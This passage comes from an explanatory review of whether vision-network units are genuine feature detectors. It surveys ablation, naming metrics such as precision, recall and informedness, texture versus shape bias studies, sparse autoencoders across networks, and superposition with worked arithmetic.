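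The choice of constant also matters. Fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the missing pattern, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting units to zero can do this. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did considerably more damage than fixing them at zero. A plausible reason is that zero is a normal value after ReLU and means the pattern is absent, whereas a constant average at every position indicates a faint trace of the pattern in every photograph.

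Ablation also tests only the finished network, so it can't establish whether the network needed selective units to learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important during the first epochs (passes through the training photographs). Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the trained network could do without many of them.

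### Turning one unit up and down

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) varied a unit's activation instead of removing the unit, and generated images to show the effect. They studied the 2,048 units in the last layer of ResNet-50 before the class scores. To make the images, they used StyleGAN-XL, which generates realistic images of ImageNet classes from a list of numbers, and fitted a linear formula that converts the classifier's activations into that list. To study a unit, they took the activations for an image of a dog, varied only that unit's activation across its normal range, and generated a new image at each step.

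Varying some units changed one part of the animal, such as the length of its ears or legs or the size of its eyes, and left the rest mostly unchanged. The researchers then fed the new images back into the classifier. They counted a unit as relevant to a class if varying it changed the class's probability by more than 0.15 on average over 100 images. One such unit was relevant to most of the breeds they tested. Varying it altered visible features such as colour or snout length, and could change the predicted breed. Border Collies were an exception, since no single unit affected their probability much.

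The results link a unit to both a visible change in the image and a change in the classifier's prediction, which neither attribution nor ablation does. The link is indirect, however, because the new prediction came from the regenerated image and not from the altered activations. It therefore also depends on the linear formula and on everything else that StyleGAN-XL changed. If the generator usually gives long-snouted dogs a different coat, the coat could cause part of the effect. Wehrheim and colleagues used only generated images, and their method does not yet work for vision transformers. The finding about longer ears came from a separate analysis, which measured changes in the image rather than in the predicted breed.

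### Causal tests from 2026

An experiment in *LINE* (2026) changed the photograph instead of the unit, using an image-editing model to erase one object and keep the rest of the scene. Erasing a volcano reduced the activation of a ResNet-50 unit labelled "volcano" to nearly zero, and erasing a steam train did the same to a "steam train" unit. These results support the labels but do not show whether the classifier relies on the units. The editing model also sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, which makes failures hard to interpret.

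*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses activation patching to study a vision transformer. The network processes an original photograph and an edited version without the evidence for the object. The researchers then copy internal values from one run into the other and check whether the decision changes. Because the network produced these values for a similar image, inserting them avoids much of the disruption that an arbitrary constant can cause. The researchers aim to find a set of connections that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on a class, and then use those connections to steer its answers.

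How a transformer relies on its detectors may be less straightforward than in the ski-resort experiment. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) identified the combinations of hidden units whose activity correlated most strongly with each class, then removed them. In the deeper half of a vision transformer, this hurt performance on other classes more than on the class that the combination tracked. For example, a combination that closely tracks beagles could matter more to the network's answers for other classes. The paper compares this to inhibitory cells in the brain, some of which carry information about a feature while suppressing the response to it. The result is tentative because the test used only ten photographs per class.

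## Does a snout unit detect snouts or something that accompanies them?

Switching a unit off can show that the classifier relies on it, but not what the unit responds to. Photographs that strongly activate a "snout" unit may also show short fur, a dark blob on a paler background, and the lawns and sofas where people photograph their dogs. Images that activate the unit at ordinary levels are more likely to show some of these patterns without the others. They might include a teddy bear or a black button on a beige coat.

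### Precision and recall of a name

Precision and recall measure how well a name fits a unit, given a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Precision is the share of images that activate the unit which also contain the named pattern. Recall is the share of images containing the pattern which also activate the unit. Suppose a researcher tries three thresholds for a "snout" unit on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a snout.

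| Threshold | Active photographs | With a snout | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Medium | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| Low | 160 | 80 | 50% | 80% |

The unit looks like a perfect snout detector to someone who sees only the ten photographs that activate it most. The test in which workers named the theme of a unit's 60 strongest images measured precision at a high threshold but could not measure recall.

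High precision and recall don't prove that the unit responds to snouts. A unit that responds only to fur might be active on all 100 photographs with a snout and on 25 others that show a furry animal from behind. Its precision for "snout" would be 80% and its recall 100%, which beats the unit in the table at its medium threshold. Precision and recall measure how often a unit's activity and snouts occur together in a particular collection of photographs. If the collection included more photographs of fur coats, the fur unit's precision for "snout" would drop.

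### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. They recorded each unit's response to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

For one of these units, 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. The unit also scored 0.92 on the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used in their ablation study. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admitted only those 60 photographs had a recall of about 5%. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of the monarchs.

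Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies, but it also lets in a great many other things. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of all other photographs that stay below the threshold. The best unit for monarchs reached an informedness of 0.91, but precision can still be low at that score because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the collection. If a threshold admits 95% of the monarchs and 5% of everything else, informedness is 0.90, but the photographs above it consist of about 1,180 monarchs and 36,000 other images, so precision is about 3%. Similarly, nearly all the photographs above the real units' best thresholds showed something other than a monarch. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the highest recall for any unit was 8%.

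Gale and colleagues also examined the units in InceptionV1 and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had matched most closely to "bus". None reached a precision of 75% for photographs of buses. They conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

This is convincing evidence against the name "monarch butterfly detector", but weaker evidence against feature detectors in general, because the researchers scored each unit against class labels. A unit that perfectly detects orange wings with black veins would still miss monarchs whose wings are hidden or edge-on in the photograph, and it would give false alarms for other butterflies with similar wings. Gale and colleagues accept that their unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. They also say that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector"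 is a matter of terminology.

ImageNet has no labels for snouts or ears. To measure a snout unit's recall, someone would first have to mark the snouts in a large and varied set of photographs. Lists of the unit's strongest examples can't replace those labels.

### Predicting less extreme activations

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could use reference images to predict the responses of 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks. They used the two-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, in which guessing would be right 50% of the time, and had about 30 crowd workers judge each unit.

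For every network, people were right about 80% of the time when the references were photographs, and synthesised images helped less. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in those trained on more images, even though the largest network had 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1 and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs in the comparison, scored slightly below InceptionV1, though most differences between networks were too small to be statistically reliable.

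As in the original experiments, the two candidates came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by keeping the same references but drawing the candidates from less extreme positions, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, only about 12,800 activate the unit more strongly than an image at that percentile. Even so, accuracy fell steeply with photographs as references and came close to 50% with synthesised images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and units that people had found easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy.

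These results are the most direct evidence that a unit's top images are a poor guide to its weaker responses. A "snout" unit might actually respond to fur. Or it may respond to snouts, but those in the less extreme photographs are too small, blurred or half hidden for people to judge which of two photographs would activate it more. The researchers found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, which rules out the explanation that the references and the candidates came from two different kinds of behaviour.

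### Scoring 70 million units without people

The researchers estimated that testing every unit of InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people.

For each candidate photograph q, the program averages its similarity to the strongly activating references, s(q, E⁺), and to the weakly activating ones, s(q, E⁻). The difference between the two averages is

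Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the candidate that activates the unit more and q⁻ the other, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

where α is a constant fitted to human answers. Suppose the stronger candidate has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the weaker one 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, which are 0.4 apart. With α = 5, p is about 88%. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

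The scores correlated at 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and tests with new participants confirmed its predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 ranked first, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). This strengthens the 2023 finding that better classifiers don't have more interpretable units, and it suggests that impressions formed from InceptionV1 may not hold for other networks.

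The score doesn't establish that a unit detects any particular thing. The main results again use only the most extreme activations. The score also doesn't depend on why two pictures look alike, so if the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs on grass, the unit can score well whether it responds to the dogs or to the grass. When Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training, its units scored above chance before training began, apparently because random weights already made them sensitive to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes form first and are later replaced by more complex ones, which are harder for people to recognise.

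### Cats with elephant skin

Texture is the accompanying pattern that researchers have studied most, because fur or feathers alone are often enough to identify an animal. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program to redraw photographs of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, so that shape and texture indicated different answers. They showed 1,280 of these images, covering 16 categories, to people and to convolutional networks, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

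People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time and InceptionV1 31.2%, so both usually chose the texture. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to favor either shape or texture, depending on its training images.

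If a network recognises a basset mainly by its coat, training is less likely to have produced a unit that responds to the outline of an ear. A unit called "floppy ear" might then be responding to the long, soft hair on the ear. But the experiment tested only the final classifications of whole networks. A network could contain reliable ear detectors that contribute too little to the class score to outweigh the texture of elephant skin.

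Geirhos and colleagues also use "texture" more broadly than usual, to mean any region whose statistics are the same throughout. A picture crowded with bottles therefore counts as a bottle texture, even though it contains the outline of every bottle. A network that chose the texture in such an image may have been recognising small shapes.

### Classifiers that see only small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a classifier can work without seeing whole objects. They altered ResNet-50 so that each unit's receptive field covered at most a small square of the image. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores. The positions of the patches therefore don't affect the result, and an image of five unconnected wheels would give the network more evidence for "bicycle"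 than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

With patches of 33×33 pixels, the network's top five guesses included the right label for 87.6% of photographs. With 17×17 patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues report 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Because each patch has its own scores, the researchers could see which patches counted as evidence. The network often identified a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Someone looking at the photographs with the highest "tench" scores would see a fish in each and have no reason to suspect the fingers. The network identified grooms mainly by the place where a suit meets a neck.

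These results undermine the argument that a network this accurate must have units that detect whether an ear is attached to a head. They don't count against ear detectors, since an ear may well fit inside a 33-pixel patch. But they also show that a lot of the accuracy can come from much smaller clues, such as a bit of fur next to a dark edge, and someone could easily give the name "floppy ear" to a unit that responded to those.

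Networks without the restriction may work differently, but Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 behaved fairly similarly. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when a program scrambled the images into textures, and parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart affected its output largely independently. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more.

### Removing one cue at a time

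Several later studies question whether the images with conflicting cues accurately measured a preference for texture over shape. In those images, the foreign texture fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture shifted the measured preference of ordinary networks towards shape by about as much as training on painted photographs had on the original test. A large part of the apparent texture bias may therefore come from how much of the image the texture covered.

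Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail while preserving strong edges. To weaken overall shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To weaken local shape, they used a 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. Twenty people took the same test.

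| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| ViT | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP ViT | 95% | 96% | 76% |

When Burgert and colleagues broke up local shapes in images, the basic ResNet-50 lost by far the most performance. Modern training more than doubled the performance it retained. CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, came closest to human performance. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape.

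This gives some support to the label "floppy ear", since the outline of an ear is a local shape. But in the researchers' measurements on ImageNet photographs, made with nearly the same settings, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% must reflect that difference. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could mislead a network. The study makes it plausible that networks rely strongly on local shape, but it doesn't show that texture matters little.

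Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, instead made separate images for each cue. Some show only shape and others only texture, and each has a single correct answer. People mostly agreed about which texture the new images showed, though they had often disagreed about the old ones. The researchers measured how highly a network ranked the correct class among all 1,000. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Two families of vision transformers trained on very large datasets, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, leaned towards shape.

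The new images come from categories that people recognise mainly by one cue, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture, so they measure how well a network can use each cue when it is informative. A dog's ear has a characteristic outline and coat, and a network with no general preference for shape or texture could still rely on either for a particular breed.

Together, the newer tests make it hard to dismiss an ear unit on the grounds that networks see only texture. But they can't confirm that the unit detects ears, because they all measured the outputs of whole networks rather than of single units.

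### Telling an ear from its fur

Photographs may never separate the shape of an ear from the texture of its fur, but a researcher can design images that do. The simplest set varies shape and texture independently. An ear with its normal coat has both, an ear modelled in smooth clay has only the shape, a flat piece of fur has only the texture, and a flat piece of clay has neither. The table shows how four hypothetical units would respond to these images. All four units could have the same floppy ears among the photographs that activate them most strongly.

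| What the unit responds to | Furry ear | Clay ear | Flat fur | Flat clay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | high | high | low | low |
| Fur | high | low | high | low |
| Ear shape and fur together | high | low | low | low |
| Either one | high | high | high | low |

The same approach can test other possible causes of a unit's activation. A researcher can replace a lawn with a plain wall, or a nose with a dark disc of the same size. Such tests are the best evidence that researchers can tell a part detector from a detector for whatever accompanies the part. The curve units in InceptionV1 passed a test of this kind, since changing the colour of a drawn curve or filling it in made little difference to their activation.

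Low responses are harder to interpret than high ones. Geirhos and colleagues also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. They point out that networks generally do badly on images unlike their training photographs, so they turned to the more natural-looking images with conflicting cues. If a unit responds weakly to a clay ear, it may depend on fur, or the clay may be too unfamiliar for the earlier layers to process normally. A strong response to the clay ear and a weak one to flat fur would be much clearer evidence for an ear detector.

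Careful design reduces this problem. The networks that Kim and colleagues tested correctly classified 46% of their shape-only images and 63% of their texture-only images. On the older images, in which the two cues conflict, the figures were 4% for shape and 21% for texture. A less drastic way to test an ear unit is to edit a real photograph so that a drooping ear stands upright and the coat stays the same. If the unit's activation barely changes, "floppy ear" is the wrong name for it.

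## How much do the detectors depend on the training labels?

Even if an ear unit passes all of these tests, it might exist only because ImageNet's labels include 120 dog breeds. To test this, researchers compare networks that learned from different labels, from captions, or from photographs alone. They also compare networks with the brains of animals, which learned to see without ImageNet's categories.

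### The same detectors under different labels

Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 and three other convolutional networks. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. This contrast often occurs at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

A high-low frequency detector can find boundaries that an ordinary edge filter misses. Suppose the pixels are (0, 1, 0, 1) on one side of a boundary and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) on the other. Both sides have an average brightness of 0.5, so a wide filter that compared the averages would give 0. The sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 3 on the first side and 0 on the second, so a unit that compared those totals would respond.

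However, all four networks had learned ImageNet's categories, so the comparison shows that the detectors persist across designs, but not whether they depend on the labels. Olah and colleagues also saw some of these low-level features in networks trained on scene photographs from Places. Telling a bedroom from an office doesn't require distinguishing huskies from Eskimo dogs, so curve detectors evidently don't depend on learning dog breeds. Object units depend much more on the training set. In the earlier comparison of two AlexNets, the ImageNet network had many dog units and the scene network had many building units.

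Switching to Places changes the photographs as well as the labels, so the dog units could have disappeared for either reason. Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They also point out that a fur unit in one network and a dog-body unit in another could have highly correlated activations but be different features. A convincing test would characterise a feature carefully in several networks and then check whether similar weights produce it in each.

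### One dictionary for three networks

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shared features on a larger scale. They trained one sparse autoencoder, with a single dictionary of 6,144 entries, on three networks: a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels; SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. At each step, they encoded one network's activations as a few active entries and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of all three networks from those entries.

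Some of the resulting entries responded to yellow, to thin wiry objects, to metal or rubber bolts, and to open animal jaws. Another responded to dogs' faces except for the eyes. DINOv2 shares these entries, so a network can apparently learn to represent a dog's face without being trained on labels such as "beagle".

To check how evenly the networks used an entry, the researchers computed

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

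where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three networks' shares of all the times the entry was active. If each network accounts for a third, H is 1. If two networks account for half each and the third for none, H is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The actual values clustered around 1 and 0.6, and more than 1,000 entries were in the top group. Many entries are therefore common to all three networks, and many others mostly to two of them.

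Equal use doesn't guarantee that an entry means the same thing in each network. An entry active on 100 patches of grass in one network, 100 patches of sky in the second and 100 patches of fur in the third would still have an H of 1. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often an entry was active in all three networks for the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important entries, this happened more than half the time. Overall, the proportion was only 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the network trained on labels. The networks therefore share a core of features closely and a much larger number loosely.

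The method may also overstate how much the networks share, because its training favors entries that help reconstruct all three. When the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each network, only 23% to 38% of the shared entries had a close match in the separate dictionaries. They take this as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training misses, but it could also mean that joint training partly creates them. Some mismatch is expected either way, since ordinary sparse autoencoders often find different features when trained twice on the same network.

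### Learning from photographs alone

Without labels, a network needs some other task, and DINOv2 learned mainly from two. In the first, one copy of the network receives part of a photograph and has to match the output of another copy that receives a different view of the same photograph. In the second, the network has to predict the representations of patches that are hidden from it. Learning what tends to occur together in a photograph helps with both tasks. For example, a view that shows only a dog's ear and one that shows only its snout should get similar outputs, so training pushes the network to treat both as signs of a dog.

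*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder to build a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2 from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 represents each image patch as 768 numbers, and the autoencoder approximated those numbers using about eight entries. The entries accounted for over 88% of the variation in the activations. Each entry had to be a mixture of activations from real photographs, which makes the dictionary more stable between training runs.

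The researchers then trained simple linear models on DINOv2's activations to name the object in a photograph, outline objects, and estimate distance. Labels were used only at this stage, after DINOv2 had learned its features, so they could affect which features a linear model relied on but not the features themselves.

Outlining relied on border entries, and the 50 most important were all active along the contours of objects, such as animals' ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. Estimating distance relied on three groups of entries. One group responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, another to shadows and soft changes of light, and the third to sudden changes between fine and coarse detail, much like high-low frequency detectors. Fel and colleagues separated the groups by altering photographs, for example by blurring away the shadows, and checking which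 entries responded differently.

Naming objects relied on a wider range of entries. For several classes, such as rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important entries was active everywhere except on the animal. It became inactive when the researchers removed the animal from the picture, so it wasn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Anyone who judged such an entry by its active patches would probably name it "grass" or "floor". This mistake is easy to make in a transformer, because attention can carry information about the animal to patches that don't show it.

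Hundreds of other entries were active only in DINOv2's registers, extra slots that don't correspond to any patch. These responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting or artistic style. Training on ImageNet labels does little to make a network record these properties, because a blurred photo of a beagle has the same label as a sharp one.

Thasarathan and colleagues also found entries that responded to converging lines, tilted views and the corners of box-shaped objects, and were active in DINOv2 but not in the other two networks. They attribute these entries to DINOv2 having to match different views of one scene. This is plausible, but DINOv2 also learned from different photographs than the network trained on labels.

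### Learning from captions

Captions give a network much more information about an image than one of 1,000 category labels does. In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, has units that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words.

The "dog snouts" unit in InceptionV1 might respond to both a photograph of a snout and a careful drawing of one, because the two share some shapes. The printed word "snout" has none of those shapes. A unit that responded to all three would be quite different, because it would have to track something closer to the meaning of the word than to any visual pattern. It would fit awkwardly with the definition of a feature detector as something that tracks one visual pattern, and a synthesised image or a set of photographs might reveal only part of what it responds to.

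The difference in training helps explain this. Being able to read would help InceptionV1 very little, because a sign in the background rarely indicates which of 1,000 objects a photograph shows. But captions often repeat or paraphrase the words in a picture, so connecting the printed word "bakery" to pictures of bread helps a network match a photograph of a bakery's sign with the caption "our local bakery".

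Results from SigLIP offer some support for this explanation. Thasarathan and colleagues found some entries that responded both to pictures of a thing and to text about it. These entries were active mainly in SigLIP, and much less so in DINOv2 and the network trained on ImageNet labels, though all three processed the same photographs. Units that combine pictures and words therefore seem to come from training on captions rather than from something peculiar to CLIP.

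### What a child saw and heard

CLIP was trained on so many captions that it is hard to know which concepts they left out. This is easier to check with a much smaller dataset. Vong and colleagues trained a network, CVCL, on about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It learned to match 600,285 frames with 37,500 transcribed remarks that adults made to the child.

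In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) looked for units that responded to things the adults never named. CLIP scored how well each of 30,427 words fitted each picture, and a program labelled each unit with the word whose scores best matched the unit's activations. Some of these words, including "rug", "stapler" and "telescope", did not occur in the transcripts.

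A program like this gives every unit a word, even when no word fits. In a copy of CVCL with random weights, it still found units for about 28% of the 200 kinds of object in the test collection, compared with slightly under 50% in the trained network. Ke and colleagues therefore tested the units on new sets of four pictures. For "rug", for example, they showed the best-matching unit one picture of a rug and three of other objects, and counted the answer as correct if the rug activated the unit most. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

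| What the network learned from | Objects named in the speech | Objects never named |
|---|---|---|
| The child's video and the speech | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| The child's video alone | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet photographs and labels | 88.2% | 93.3% |

CVCL did almost as well on unnamed objects as on named ones. A network trained on the same child's video without any speech did about as well as CVCL. This second result is better evidence about the role of language, and it suggests that the words contributed very little on this test.

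The test was fairly easy, however. Every picture showed one object on a white background, and a unit that responded to flat patterned surfaces could often pick a rug out from a stapler, a hat and a telescope. The researchers also used pictures from the same collection to help choose the units, and could test only objects for which they had found a unit. They had no access to the original video, so they couldn't check how often the child had seen each object. The results show that units can become useful for recognising unnamed objects, but not that CVCL has a rug detector.

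Ke and colleagues also compared CVCL's layers with those of an ImageNet network of the same design by measuring whether the two networks treat the same images as similar. The early layers resembled each other. The last layer of CVCL had little in common with any layer of the ImageNet network, and its units matched fewer kinds of objects and scenes. So two networks of the same design can have similar edge and texture detectors but very different object detectors. The main reason is probably that the child's home contained far less variety than ImageNet, though the two networks also had different training tasks.

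### Detectors in the mouse's brain

Some low-level detectors have well-established counterparts in animals. Simple cells resemble edge filters. Complex cells respond to stripes at one angle regardless of exactly where the light and dark bands fall, much like units that respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Neuroscientists also believe that the brain contains curve detectors.

In these cases, researchers knew or suspected that the cells existed before they examined the networks. Olah and colleagues suggested that the evidence would be much stronger if researchers found a feature in a network before biologists found it in a brain. Some neuroscientists told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

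Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to synthesise the image that should excite a given neuron most. They also synthesised 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of that response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. On average, the varied images produced about 75% of the response to the best image, so the network's predictions were slightly too high but broadly right.

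Comparing the 20 images showed which features each neuron needed and which could vary with little effect on its response. Some neurons behaved like simple cells, and a few like complex cells. Many had a receptive field with two parts, one that responded to a particular pattern in a particular place and another that responded to any piece of a certain texture. When Ding and colleagues built new images with this two-part structure, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that used a texture for the whole receptive field.

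In 77% of the neurons, the part that accepted any piece of the texture preferred finer detail than the other part, as in a high-low frequency detector. To test whether this helps with boundaries, the researchers took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and angles. Of the neurons they tested, 99.1% preferred an image containing a boundary to one with uniform stripes. The preferred boundary was more often a difference in stripe width than in angle. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes, so the procedure does not by itself produce a preference for boundaries. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, described such differences in a University of Göttingen announcement as the signals needed to separate an object from its background.

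Ding and colleagues, however, showed the striped birds to the network that predicts the neurons' responses, not to the mice, so the test is only as reliable as the predictions. The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is also an interpretation. The preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025) concluded in its abstract that universal visual representations govern both brains and artificial networks. The published abstract omits this conclusion, and in the discussion the researchers propose only that the arrangement may be common to both.

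### Why do the same detectors keep appearing?

One explanation is that the detectors reflect the visual world. Photographs of almost anything contain edges, curves and objects in front of smoother backgrounds, so detecting these is useful whatever the task. The rival explanation is that the agreement is weak evidence because the networks share many design choices and training methods, and often the same photographs. Even different photographs are alike in some ways, because people tend to put the subject in the middle and the background out of focus.

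For low-level detectors, the first explanation fits the evidence better. Curve detectors appear in vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. The early layers of CVCL resemble those of networks trained on ImageNet, although a toddler's camera produces very different pictures from a photographer's. Some mouse neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors, although they are built differently and learn differently from both kinds of network. There would be no reason to expect this resemblance if the detectors were only a response to photographers' habits, such as blurring backgrounds.

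Detectors for snouts and ears depend more on the training data. CVCL and the ImageNet network have the same design, but their last layers diverged. DINOv2 was trained without labels and still represents dogs' faces, so labels don't seem to be necessary even for these detectors. But a network that wasn't trained to distinguish beagles from bassets may well have fewer units for the details of dogs' ears.

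A direct test would change only the labels and keep the photographs and the network's design the same. Researchers could merge the 120 breeds into a single class, "dog", retrain InceptionV1, and count the ear and snout units. None of these studies did this, so the claim that breed labels produce ear detectors rests on comparisons in which the photographs or the training task also changed.

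## What can be done when one unit responds to unrelated things?

Counting ear and snout units is straightforward only if each unit responds to one thing, but some units respond strongly to several unrelated things. No single name will fit such a polysemantic unit, however carefully someone studies it. These units are the main reason many researchers now look for features in directions rather than in single units.

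### Cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars

Olah and colleagues describe unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The images synthesised for it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the unit responds to each of these rather than to something they have in common. Headlights and a grille look a little like a face, but that resemblance wouldn't explain why the unit also responds to legs.

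A unit can respond to pictures that look very different without being polysemantic. For example, the unit at the end of the dog-head circuit responds to dogs' heads whether they face left or right.

Most of the methods described so far work badly on a unit like 4e:55. Network Dissection would give it one name at most. Removing it could affect the scores for both cats and cars, so the damage wouldn't reveal which pattern mattered. The weights are also ambiguous, because a positive weight from 4e:55 to a later unit could mean that cats' faces are evidence for the pattern that unit detects, or that cars are. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weights between them stand for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine these separately.

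### A car detector spread over dog units

A network can mix patterns that it has already learned to separate. In InceptionV1, the clean car unit in module 4c, mentioned earlier, doesn't feed a clean car unit in the next layer. It connects to several units that mainly detect dogs. This is evidence against the idea that a unit responds to unrelated things because the network never learned to tell them apart.

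Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They believe it saves units, because the layer can represent cars without setting a unit aside for them. A later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

### How three features fit into two units

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a layer with two units that has to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

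A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

For simplicity, these units can take negative values. The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the products. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the reading for A is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5 each. ReLU replaces the two negative readings with 0, which removes the error.

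| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both present, the reading for each is half of what it should be. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty image.

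The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature appears in 1% of images, independently of the others. Only about 1% of the images with any of these features have two or more, so the readings are nearly always right. If each feature appears in half of all images, 57% of the images with any of them have two or more, and the readings are wrong more often than not.

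Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turn this into a formula. The interference between two features is

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the overlap between their directions (−0.5 in the example), π is how often both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. In the example M is 1, so I is −0.00005 when each feature is present in 1% of images and −0.125 when each is present in half of them. The interference is 2,500 times as large although the directions haven't changed. Costa and Tolooshams ran their experiments mainly on a language model, but the formula applies to any set of directions.

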